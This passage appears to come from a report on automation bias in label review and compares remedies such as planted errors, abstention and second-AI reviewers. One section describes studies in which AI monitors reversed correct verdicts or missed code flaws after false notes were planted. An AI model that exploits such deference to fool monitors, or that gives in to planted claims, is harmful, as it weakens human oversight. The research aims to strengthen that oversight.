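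Reviewers are also more likely to agree with the label if only disagreement requires a written reason, as it did in the Polish job centres. The extra typing in Beck and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. Requiring a reason for agreement too would remove this incentive, but reviewers could still copy the software's rationale. The form could instead ask for the strongest evidence against the reviewer's decision, which is less likely to appear beside the label.

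A firm can plant errors to see which ones reviewers catch. In airport security, software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A firm could similarly put wrong labels on a few cases with known answers and stop any resulting decision before it takes effect.

Planted errors can also give a reviewer a reason to open files. Suppose that 2% of real labels are wrong, opening a file costs her 10, doing so catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs her 200. Opening a file saves her 3.2 on average, which is less than it costs, so she doesn't do it. If one case in twenty is a planted error, about 7% of the labels she sees are wrong, and opening a file saves her about 11, which is slightly more than it costs. This works only if missing a planted error costs her as much as missing a real one, and if she cannot recognise the planted cases.

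At that rate, a reviewer who handles 800 labels a month would see 40 planted errors. If she caught 20, her true catch rate would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so a firm should not rank people on one month's results. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A firm that planted only obvious errors, like the garbled numbers in the emissions experiment, would get a reassuring result that had little to do with how well its reviewers catch real errors.

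### Labels on only some cases

A firm can withhold doubtful labels instead of making people check them. Take the earlier example in which reviewers are right 70% of the time on their own, 85% with a correct label and 50% with a wrong one. Suppose the software can sort its labels into two equal groups, one 95% accurate and the other only 40% accurate. Reviewers are right about 74% of the time if they see every label, and about 77% of the time if the software withholds the less accurate group.

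The software could also decide on its own the cases where it is very reliable, and leave people to judge the rest without a label. That saves time, but someone would have to keep checking a sample of the automatic decisions to notice if the software became less accurate. For decisions about people, full automation also brings the stricter legal duties described in the previous section.

Showing that a label is doubtful may not be enough. In one version of the meal experiment, the AI displayed its confidence when that confidence was low, and participants did no better than with the ordinary explanation. They still saw a suggested answer. Abstention would remove the suggestion, and would also avoid the penalty for disagreement in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

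An abstention has to be visible, because a manager may read an empty field as a sign that all is well. The label "Evidence does not settle this" makes clear that the software checked the case but could not classify it. The firm then needs to give the manager time to read those cases. Otherwise, she may treat every abstention as "not at risk" and make more omission errors than before.

### A second AI as reviewer

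A second AI could check every label using little staff time, and it would not face pressure from a manager. But its check is independent only if the first label does not influence it and it makes different mistakes from the first AI. Two studies from 2026 found that the first label often does influence the second AI.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI models tools to inspect another AI's work and judge whether that AI had completed its task. When the researchers added a false note that an expert had reached the opposite verdict, the models reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. In two of the four models, most of these reversals came after the model had investigated and reached the correct conclusion. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but also prevented some useful corrections.

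In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, partly because the models searched for the check and found it. This suggests that a second AI reviewing a status label may be least reliable when the label is green. The Sandia experts' clearest losses also came from a label that wrongly cleared an excerpt.

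Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. Liu and Gao got a better result by having a model check each note against the code in a separate step and then showing it which notes had failed. When the notes were falsely reassuring, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. The gain for a second model was smaller and could be due to chance.

Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 labels are wrong, and a second AI would catch 80 of them without seeing the labels. If seeing the labels makes it abandon 40% of those correct verdicts, the highest rate Brown and colleagues found, it catches only 48 and misses 52 instead of 20. The firm can avoid this loss by hiding each label and its rationale until the second AI has given its own answer.

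The two AIs can still make the same mistakes. If 50 of the wrong labels come from something missing in the transcript, such as tone of voice, a second AI reading the same transcript cannot detect them, however accurate it is. A manager who sees that the two systems agree may also feel safer and check less. The firm should therefore measure how many known errors the second AI catches, rather than how often it agrees with the first.

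### The remedies compared

None of the trials in this section observed professionals in their ordinary work. The veterinary radiologists read real X-rays, but as participants in a study. The physicians judged fictitious patients in a study that did not test a remedy. The evidence for written reasons, planted errors and abstention comes mostly from models and calculations, so these remedies carry less weight in the table than those that experimenters have tested directly.

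| Remedy | Strength of evidence | Tested on | Extra time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the label | Moderate: fewer errors at first, but the gain can fade once the label appears | Online participants and 19 veterinary radiologists | The time needed to judge the case alone |
| Compulsory pause | Limited: helpful in two experiments | Study participants, mostly online | 10 to 30 seconds |
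| Explanation that is easy to check | Moderate for mazes, unknown for status labels | Online workers | Little, and it may save time |
| General warning | Weak: one clear success and one null result | Online participants | Almost none |
| Higher stakes | Weak, with a trend in the wrong direction | Study participants | Longer decisions |
| Reasons for every decision | Indirect: only extra work for rejection was tested | Annotation participants | About 30 seconds |
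| Planted errors | Calculation | No trial described here | About 5% more cases, plus any extra reading |
| Withholding doubtful labels | Models and calculation | No trial described here | The time needed to judge those cases alone |
| Second AI that sees the first label | Two studies found that it often defers | AI models | Almost none for staff |
| Second AI that checks claims separately | Limited: a clear gain for one of two models | AI models | Almost none for staff |
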